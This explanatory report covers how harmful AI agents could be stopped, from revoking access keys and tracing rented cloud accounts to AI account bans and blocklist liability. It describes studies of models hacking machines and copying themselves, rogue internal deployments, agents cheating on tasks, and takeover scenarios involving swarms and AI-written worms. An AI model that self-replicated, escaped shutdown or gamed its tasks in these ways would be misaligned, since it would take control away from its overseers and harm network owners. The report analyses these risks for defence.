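Many attacking agents use a model that stays on its developer's servers. The agent's software runs on another computer and sends each step of its work to the model, which replies with the next command. The developer can stop these replies in seconds by canceling the agent's access key, wherever the software is running and without affecting other customers. Commands already under way may finish, and any stolen passwords will still work, so the victim still has to clean up.

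*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who counts the need to pay for computing as part of "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An attacker who switches to an open model escapes the developer's monitoring but still has to pay for computing.

An agent working inside a developer's systems could be harder to stop, because it may be able to start copies of itself that nobody approved. METR calls this a rogue deployment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very robust against a company actively trying to shut them down.

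An AI agent could seek more computing power to help it solve a task or cheat on it, even if it has no desire for freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that training rewards models for pursuing solutions aggressively, and the agents METR tested routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

METR's reassuring finding depends on the company trying to stop the agents. OpenAI could have stopped its hacking tests at any time before the July intrusion, but the people in charge didn't yet understand the evidence. The finding also dates from the spring, and developers have built stronger models since.

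### On rented computers

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), he imagines an AI system that moves from its developer's servers to rented ones, and says there would then be "no one to turn you off".

A cloud company could turn off the computers running a harmful AI agent, but it would first have to know which customer to stop. It can see who is paying and how much computing they use, but it doesn't normally look at what they run, so a harmful agent may look just like a start-up testing a chatbot. If a victim reports the address that attacked it and the exact time, the cloud company can find the account. It should copy the disks before deleting anything, because they may show which model the agent used and whether it has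 accounts elsewhere. Other cloud companies could then search for the same payment details.

The cost of renting hardware also limits how far a harmful AI system can spread. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade got AI models to copy themselves between computers. The smallest model that managed it runs on a single data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Renting one costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. An agent would have to earn or steal that money, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange could notice any of the payments.

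### Do cloud companies have to check their customers?

The Commerce Department proposed a general duty to check cloud customers in January 2024, but the United States doesn't appear to have adopted one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024) explains that US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and report transactions that could let those customers train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. AGORA's database of AI laws and policies lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

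The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the aim but objected to the amount of data involved. According to CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, companies would have had to keep foreign customers' names, card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and records of every login for long periods. US customers would have had to prove they were American. CDT also argued that an existing privacy law prohibits some of the reports unless the government first obtains a subpoena or similar order.

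The proposal would have helped investigators trace a rented computer to a person, but it would have done little to stop an agent from renting one. The reporting duty covered training a large model, while an agent that copies itself only needs to run one. An agent could also use a stolen identity. The UK government's AI Security Institute has included identity checks in its tests of AI models. Models did best on simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power.

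A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) attributes it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give certain foreign companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence.

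The rule requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers belong to the restricted group, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The resulting records could help an investigator identify who is behind an account.

But the threshold is far above what a harmful agent needs. It equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiment needs two of these chips, so a customer could run about 375 copies before reaching the threshold. The rule is meant to keep large amounts of computing power from China and other rivals, not to identify what small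 customers are running.

### Can AI systems copy themselves onto other computers?

If an AI agent runs on rented computers, their owner can remove it. To avoid that, the agent could break into other people's computers and install itself there. RepliBench, a set of tasks published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, tests the abilities this would take. The tasks cover getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running.

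In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They still struggled with the later stages, which involve installing copies and keeping them running. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. It had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate.

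Results like these are sensitive to how researchers count success. Air and colleagues note that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent when it had ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeds on just 7 percent of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten:

`1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%`

Allowing ten attempts may be a fair way to test a patient attacker, who needs only one success, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody.

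RepliBench tested each ability separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested them together by asking models to break into a computer, install a working copy of an AI model there, and get it to respond. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, or 33 percent. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, up from 6 percent for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. The Claude models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

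These figures leave out attempts in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62 percent of the time, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate to 7 percent. The rate without refusals is probably the better guide to the danger, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it not to refuse.

In an experiment on four machines that researchers had set up, copies of an AI model could make more copies of themselves. From a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from the machine in Canada to those in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment.

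Real networks would be harder to attack. Each target in the experiment had one easy weakness, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The researchers also told the models which machine to attack, and every machine had a suitable GPU. Few servers on the public internet have one, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding those that are also reachable and vulnerable.

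The experiment measured whether models can replicate, and a model that can may never try unless somebody tells it to. Air and colleagues report that AI developers once gave this ability more weight in their safety policies. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases, and Anthropic has dropped it from one of its main safety thresholds. Those decisions were easier to defend when models could complete only some of the steps needed to replicate.

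### On hijacked computers

CrowdStrike and its partners isolated the Sality botnet in August 2026 by exploiting the infected machines' reliance on contact with each other. In the Palisade experiment, however, each copy had the full model on its own disk and could keep running without outside instructions, so there was no control server to seize or domain to sinkhole. There would also be no built-in command to make every copy delete itself, like the one the FBI used against PlugX.

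Removal then falls to the people responsible for each machine. The owner can disconnect it, wipe it and fix the weakness that let the agent in. If the owner doesn't respond, the hosting company or internet provider can cut the machine off. National response teams can pass on warnings, and police may be able to get a warrant to clean machines remotely, though they would need a reliable way to do it.

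An AI model is harder to hide than most malware. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes roughly 16 minutes over a fast business connection (one gigabit per second) and 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Running the model also puts a heavy load on the GPU. Air and colleagues list large transfers, unusual GPU activity, newly installed AI servers and network scanning as signs to look for.

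All of these except the scanning are routine at a company that develops AI, which is also where suitable GPUs are most common. A defender could reduce false alarms by keeping a list of approved AI servers and investigating any that aren't on it. A university with hundreds of researchers who install whatever they like would find this much harder than a bank.

### How quickly would responders have to work?

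A few copies that responders miss can replace the ones they remove. The following example is illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast such a population would grow. Every day the number of copies grows by a fraction r, and responders then remove a fraction q of the total:

`copies tomorrow = copies today × (1 + r) × (1 − q)`

The number falls only if (1 + r)(1 − q) is less than 1, which means

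`q > r / (1 + r)`

If the number of copies grows by 50 percent a day, responders have to remove more than a third of them each day for the total to fall. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

| Share removed each day | Daily change | What happens to 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Up 5% | Grow to about 4,300 in 30 days |
| 40% | Down 10% | Fall to one in about 66 days |
| 50% | Down 25% | Fall to one in about 24 days |
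| 60% | Down 40% | Fall to one in about 14 days |

A small increase in the removal rate makes a large difference near the threshold. If responders remove 30 percent of the copies a day, the total keeps growing, but at 40 percent they eventually remove them all. Even then, they have to remove about 6,000 copies to get rid of the original 1,000, because another 5,000 appear during the cleanup.

Companies don't usually find intruders that fast. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days, from a 2024 report by Mandiant. If a copy were equally likely to be found on any day, responders would find about 6.7 percent of copies daily, and could shrink the population only if it grew by less than about 7 percent a day. Copies of a large AI model might be easier to notice than the intruders in Mandiant's data, but responders would still need to be several times faster to cope with growth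 of 50 percent.

In the experiment, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, which would allow much faster growth than 50 percent a day. That growth couldn't last, because the copies would run out of machines. Suppose only 2,000 suitable computers are within reach and copies already occupy half of them. About half of the attempts that would have worked now fail because the machine is already taken, so daily growth falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the share of copies that responders must remove each day falls from 33 to 20 percent. Patching has the same effect, since it puts machines out of reach before an agent gets to them. If responders wipe a machine without fixing the weakness, they make it available again.

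Cost matters less when a harmful AI system runs on hijacked computers than on computers rented to run it, because the victim pays. But a company that rents its GPUs by the hour may notice the extra charges before its security team finds the agent.

Uneven detection makes the problem worse. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 copies are at companies that remove 60 percent of them a day, and the other 50 are on neglected machines where nobody looks for them. On the first day, responders remove 57 percent of all copies, far above the threshold. Ten days later, about six copies remain at the well-defended companies, but about 2,900 are on the neglected machines. Better detection at the well-defended companies would hardly change this result. Warning the owners of the neglected machines would help much more, so the free reports that Shadowserver sends to network owners could be very valuable.

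### Open-weight models that people have already downloaded

Wiping every hijacked machine would still leave an open-weight model in circulation. The developer can delete its own copy and ask repositories such as Hugging Face to delete theirs, but copies people have downloaded remain.

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released an open-weight model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew it because the team had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the model soon uploaded it again. They probably broke no rules, because Microsoft had published it under a permissive licence. When Meta's first Llama model, intended only for approved researchers, leaked in March 2023, Meta sent legal notices to some of the sites involved. But the file was already spreading through BitTorrent, where there was no single host to contact.

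Removal is much more likely to succeed if it happens early. Suppose each person who downloads a model has a 1 percent chance of uploading it somewhere else. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10 percent after ten downloads and 63 percent after 100. After 1,000, it is practically certain. A popular model can pass 1,000 downloads within hours, so a repository has to check models before publication to keep dangerous ones out of circulation.

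Late removal can still slow new users down. A repository can remove obvious copies by name and block files with the same hash as the original, though a small edit to the file will defeat the hash check. This would probably deter someone who is only curious, but not a criminal who can follow a link on a forum. It could also slow an agent down slightly. In most of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was on, but in a minority it fetched them from Hugging Face. Without the repository, those agents would have had to make the copy themselves.

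The developer also cannot rely on safeguards it built into the model. The UK AI Security Institute says people can remove them quickly and cheaply, although it considers several countermeasures promising.

The remaining defence is to fix the weaknesses a closed model can exploit before an open model can exploit them too. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, its developer can still monitor and ban users. A few months later an open model may have the same ability, and nobody will be able to withdraw it. A large bank might fix its weaknesses in that time, but Gulf News notes that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to patch software and build defences.

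### Could a swarm take over the internet?

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He said this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Dario Amodei accepts that the July intrusion at Hugging Face did little economic damage, but thinks a more capable swarm with similar goals could have been catastrophic, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He therefore wants the industry to slow down while safety research catches up. His plan includes outside evaluators inside AI companies and possible antitrust waivers to let US developers coordinate on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

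Several experts blame the July intrusion on poor security. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the environments meant to contain them were extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called it negligence. Sabin adds that OpenAI had turned off the models' safety filters for the test.

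By its own account, OpenAI missed several warnings before the intrusion, which supports these critics. Their argument is about how the agents got out, while Amodei's is mainly about what more capable agents could do afterwards, so both can be right. Amodei also points out that carelessness isn't confined to one company, since Anthropic and other developers have had similar, less severe incidents. If containment depends on every developer being careful all the time, some agents will eventually get out.

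The stronger objections concern scale. Numa Dhamani, of the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many networks and technologies. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News that the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could replicate on other systems. He added that the smartest models need huge data centres and few places could host them.

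The Palisade experiment had provided some of that evidence four months earlier. Thickstun is still right that the most capable models are much harder to move than the ones that copied themselves. A swarm would face a trade-off, since smaller models can run in more places but are worse at breaking in, though this trade-off eases each time a small model improves.

A swarm might not need a GPU on every machine, either. Sabin reports that researchers at Calif, a security company, used AI models to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Once written, a worm like that is ordinary software and doesn't need a GPU. An agent on a few well-equipped computers could write one, release it on millions of ordinary machines, and produce new versions whenever defenders learned to stop the current one. Lee's leash would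 restrict the agent but not the worm. Defenders could try to remove the worm with the methods used against earlier botnets, but they would have to find the agent to stop new versions.

Disrupting a small part of the internet can also cause serious damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, although it affected fewer than 1 percent of Windows computers. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Madduluri sells protection against such attacks, but the CrowdStrike failure showed that one supplier's mistake can have a global effect.

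Amodei's literal prediction therefore looks unlikely to come true by next September. A botnet that AI agents keep repairing, and that defenders can shrink but not eliminate, seems much more plausible. He gave few details of how a takeover would happen, so people may struggle to agree whether the prediction has come true.

### Last resorts

If a harmful AI system spread worldwide and responders were losing, governments might consider measures that harm everyone. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI designed to fight the harmful system. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none would work reliably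 and all could cause severe collateral damage.

The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploding far above the atmosphere, which can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. A United States test of such a weapon over the Pacific in 1962 knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, but some data centres with shielding and backup generators might survive. Other nuclear powers could mistake the launch for an attack.

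The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require tens of thousands of separately run networks to disconnect. Payments, deliveries and emergency services would fail, and responders would lose their main way of sending each other warnings and patches. If the copies were as self-contained as the ones in the Palisade experiment, they would keep running on their own machines and could start spreading again when the network came back. A shutdown would give more time only to people who could get to the machines and clean them.

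Using specialised AI to remove a harmful system might do less physical damage, but the AI would have to enter millions of computers without their owners' permission. A mistake could spread as widely as the harmful system, and defenders would have to be sure they could switch the specialised AI off afterwards.

If a system depends on powerful GPUs, governments could take the less destructive step of asking data centres to disconnect or inspect the machines able to run it. This would interrupt a great many AI services but leave most of the internet working. Governments would need to establish in advance where those machines are and whom to call. The approach wouldn't stop a worm that runs on ordinary computers.

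RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Proper attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. At the illustrative growth rate of 50 percent a day, 1,000 copies left alone for that week would have become about 17,000.

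## Who answers for wrongful blocking?

Suppose a criminal takes over a mail account at the furniture maker and spends an afternoon sending phishing emails from it. A volunteer correctly adds the company's domain to a shared blocklist. The furniture maker regains the account that evening, but nobody removes the entry, and its invoices to every customer whose mail provider uses the list bounce for three weeks. It finds out when a customer phones to ask about a missing invoice. The mail provider says it only follows the list, and the list's publisher says it doesn't block anyone's mail and may not reveal who made the report.

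If only one mail provider had wrongly blocked the furniture maker, it would have lost touch with a few customers. A shared list can cut it off from most of its customers at once, without any single company accepting responsibility.

### The marketer who sued Spamhaus

In 2006 e360 Insight, an email marketing company near Chicago, sued the British-based Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus answered the suit but then told the court that it would no longer defend itself. The judge therefore ruled for e360 by default and awarded it $11,715,000 based on its owner's sworn statement, according to the Seventh Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). An earlier appeals ruling had upheld the default judgment but thrown out the award. It also lifted an injunction that barred Spamhaus from listing e360, Leyden reported in *Court junks $11m judgment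 against Spamhaus*.

e360 then had to prove its losses. It raised its estimate to $135 million and produced 16 new witnesses after the deadline, so the judge excluded them and awarded $27,002. In 2011 the appeals court cut that to $3, because e360 had counted lost revenue instead of lost profit.

The case is a weak precedent because no court decided whether e360 was a spammer, but it shows how hard it would be for a wrongly listed company to prove its losses. e360 had asked who decided to list it, and the judge refused to make Spamhaus answer because the deadline for such requests had passed. The Seventh Circuit thought the refusal did little harm. Spamhaus gave its list away online without recording who used it, so its staff probably couldn't have said how many of e360's emails had been blocked.

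### US immunity and its limits

The 2015 Act's protection from lawsuits doesn't mention blocking, so US security companies rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 protects a service that in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material.

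Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed software that showed them adverts. Kaspersky's security software classed it as adware, and Zango complained that users couldn't install it even after clicking "Allow". In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that Kaspersky was immune from liability. Zango had given up the argument that its software wasn't objectionable, so the court didn't decide how much freedom a security company has to choose what it blocks. One judge warned that unlimited freedom would let a company block rivals, or block anyone "merely at its malicious whim".

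That warning became important when Malwarebytes and Enigma went to court. The two companies had sold competing security software for eight years without flagging each other's products. On 5 October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs", and its software began to quarantine two of Enigma's programs. Enigma sued two days later. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs scared people into thinking they needed the software.

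In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that Section 230 doesn't protect blocking meant to suppress competition. The third objected that nothing in the law treats competitors differently. The majority allowed Enigma to try to prove that Malwarebytes had meant to suppress competition, but did not find that it had.

The lower court dismissed the suit again, this time because it considered Malwarebytes's labels opinions. In 2023 the appeals court disagreed. It held that "malicious" and "threat" were factual claims that could be false, but that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be a factual claim. In 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the suit continue in *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*. More than seven years after Enigma sued, no court had decided whether the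 labels were accurate.

Supporters of security companies dislike these rulings. The dissenting judge in 2023 said the decision sent "a chilling message" (Eslinger, 2023, *9th Circ. Revives Lanham Act Suit As Dissent Raises Red Flag*). Goldman, a law professor who had backed Malwarebytes's attempt to reach the Supreme Court, makes a similar complaint in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*. A seller of fake antivirus software could call itself a competitor of every real antivirus company, and even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive to fight for years. The 2023 ruling also makes a vague label legally safer than a clear one, although a clear one would be more useful to the company it describes.

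Still, without some limit, a security company could disable a rival's product and never have to justify it. Enigma alleges that Malwarebytes gave no formal explanation when Enigma's affiliate asked in 2018 why it was blocking a new product.

The limit also matters for AI developers, because those that share warnings about distillation compete with the companies they accuse. Section 230 may not fit their case well anyway, because it protects restricting access to "material", while a developer that bans a customer is refusing to provide a service.

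### Reasons and complaints under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act normally requires a hosting service that removes a user's content or suspends an account to tell the user which rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also handle complaints for free and can't let software alone decide them. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions aren't binding.

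| Who blocks | Must it give reasons? | Must it hear complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| Social network or online marketplace | Yes | Yes, unless it is a small company |
| Web hosting company | Yes | No |
| Internet provider or DNS resolver | No, but its terms must describe its restrictions | No |
| Publisher of a blocklist | Probably not, since it stores nothing for the people it lists | Probably not |
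| AI chatbot | For features that count as hosting | For features that count as an online platform |

The law would therefore do little for the furniture maker, whose problem began with a blocklist. It also doesn't require hosts to give reasons for acting against deceptive bulk advertising.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) does not fit AI chatbots neatly because most conversations with them are private. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search feature, its catalogue of customised chatbots, a video generator and a developer forum.

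The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has to comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The extra duties mainly concern assessing and reducing risks to society, and don't by themselves give banned ChatGPT users a new right of appeal.

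Independent review also works badly if the reviewer can't see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent dispute bodies, reports that platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The centre then tends to decide in the user's favour by default. Such a decision doesn't establish whether the suspension was right, and the platform can ignore it.

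### What AI developers publish about bans

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months, most recently in the July 2026 update of *System Trust and Reporting*. The table also includes earlier figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans reversed |
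|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and reversed about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become better at finding mistakes. The published totals aren't enough to tell which, because they don't include the reasons for bans or how long appeals took.

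OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page includes government requests and child-safety reports but no worldwide total of bans or appeals. Its Digital Services Act reports include complaint figures, but only for the EU. Users may not learn much about their own cases either, since OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" notify them of its reasons.

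On 18 April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American payments company. The notice cited signals of policy violations and said that staff had checked them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, but it didn't name the policy. Belo's technology chief complained publicly, and more than 15 hours later Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised, as Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reported. Belo's chief credited Twitter, which suggests that a company with fewer followers might have waited longer.

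On 5 June a fault at OpenAI suspended some accounts by mistake. OpenAI marked the incident as resolved in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status updates. But a reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, suggested that one user's appeal might have been reviewed before the wider fix. If so, a reviewer could have rejected an appeal from someone suspended by mistake.

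### What a reversal rate can't tell you

If 10.6 percent of appeals succeed, it doesn't follow that 10.6 percent of bans are wrong. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts may just open more. On the other hand, some innocent users never appeal, and reviewers reject some who do. If reviewers reverse only bans that were wrong, then

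`wrongful bans = bans reversed / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of them who succeed)`

Suppose half of the users whom Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed, and 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. Its 42,000 reversals would imply 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9 percent of all its bans. If only a tenth appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, the number would be 840,000, or 7.4 percent. Both estimates are consistent with the published figures. Anthropic could narrow the range by having independent reviewers check a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

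Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Platforms in the EU have reversed about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission, but many of those decisions concerned single posts. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, which covers the blogging service Tumblr, puts successful user appeals at 42 percent of the total. Leaving out duplicates would raise that to 47 percent. A high rate may mean that a company makes many mistakes, or that it is unusually willing to correct them.

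### Surveillance, censorship and competition

Critics of sharing worry first about surveillance. An AI developer can read what its customers ask, and if it shares its suspicions, other companies and governments learn about them too. OpenAI publicly reported 146 government requests for users' content for the first half of 2026. But a developer can volunteer a warning without such a request, and the public may never learn of that warning. The 2015 Act requires companies to remove unrelated personal details, but the person concerned usually can't check whether they did.

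The second worry is censorship. The European Commission found that in the first half of 2025, 99 percent of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms and conditions. If several companies adopt the same list, its publisher's rules can determine who gets to use all of their services, without a vote or a court order. Senator Paul raised a version of this concern when he objected to government pressure on social media companies.

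A third concern is that companies will use security as an excuse to exclude rivals. In April Anthropic suspended the account of Peter Steinberger, who created the agent platform OpenClaw and works for OpenAI, then reinstated it within hours. Steinberger thought that testing a feature had triggered the ban, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. The article gives no evidence of an anticompetitive motive, but Anthropic hadn't officially explained the ban, so it was hard for outsiders to rule one out.

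Defenders reply that explanations help attackers. If they told a group like GTG-20006 that they had linked its accounts through a payment card, the group would know what to change next time. Publishing names can also expose the people who report criminals. In its lawsuit, e360 demanded the names, jobs and pay of Spamhaus's employees and volunteers.

This is a good argument for keeping detection methods secret, but a poor one for refusing to say which rule somebody broke. A criminal who used Claude to write malware learns almost nothing from a notice that gives "malware" as the reason, whereas Belo would have learned what it had to disprove. Keeping the block itself secret is even harder to justify, except briefly during a police investigation, because an attacker usually notices when something stops working.

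### Which safeguards are worth the cost?

Suppose a list wrongly includes 100 companies. Half find out on the first day and complain, and the rest never do. Without any safeguard, each entry lasts 320 days, about the average for the domains that Italy's Piracy Shield affected.

| Safeguard | Total days of wrongful blocking |
|---|---|
| None | 32,000 |
| Removal two days after a complaint | 16,100 |
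| Expiry after 30 days | 3,000 |
| Both | 1,600 |

Expiry helps more in this example because it also removes companies that don't know they are on the list. But someone has to recheck the entries that are still dangerous. If each check takes a minute, a list of 10,000 entries needs about 167 hours of work a month, roughly one full-time job. Software could do much of it, for instance by checking whether a phishing page is still online.

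Quick removal from the list helps most in the first few days, when a wrongly blocked company that depends on email or an AI model may be losing money every hour. Criminals will also request removal, so the publisher could remove an entry quickly the first time and demand more evidence after a repeat offence. The publisher also has to send the removal to everyone who copied the list, or their copies will keep blocking the company.

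Naming the source of each entry takes little effort. It helps subscribers spot copied reports and gives the furniture maker someone to ask. A publisher can protect volunteers by naming the organisation that made the report and keeping the individual's name private. The DSA similarly requires a host to identify the person who complained only where strictly necessary.

Independent review costs the most, because skilled people have to examine each case. It would be wasteful for an internet address that will have a different user next week, but reasonable for a person whom several AI developers have banned on the same evidence. The reviewer could see that evidence in confidence, so that attackers wouldn't learn how detection works. The rules would need to set a deadline for developers to hand it over. A developer that missed the deadline could restore the account and monitor it more closely,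 which would let an innocent user back in without leaving a criminal unobserved.
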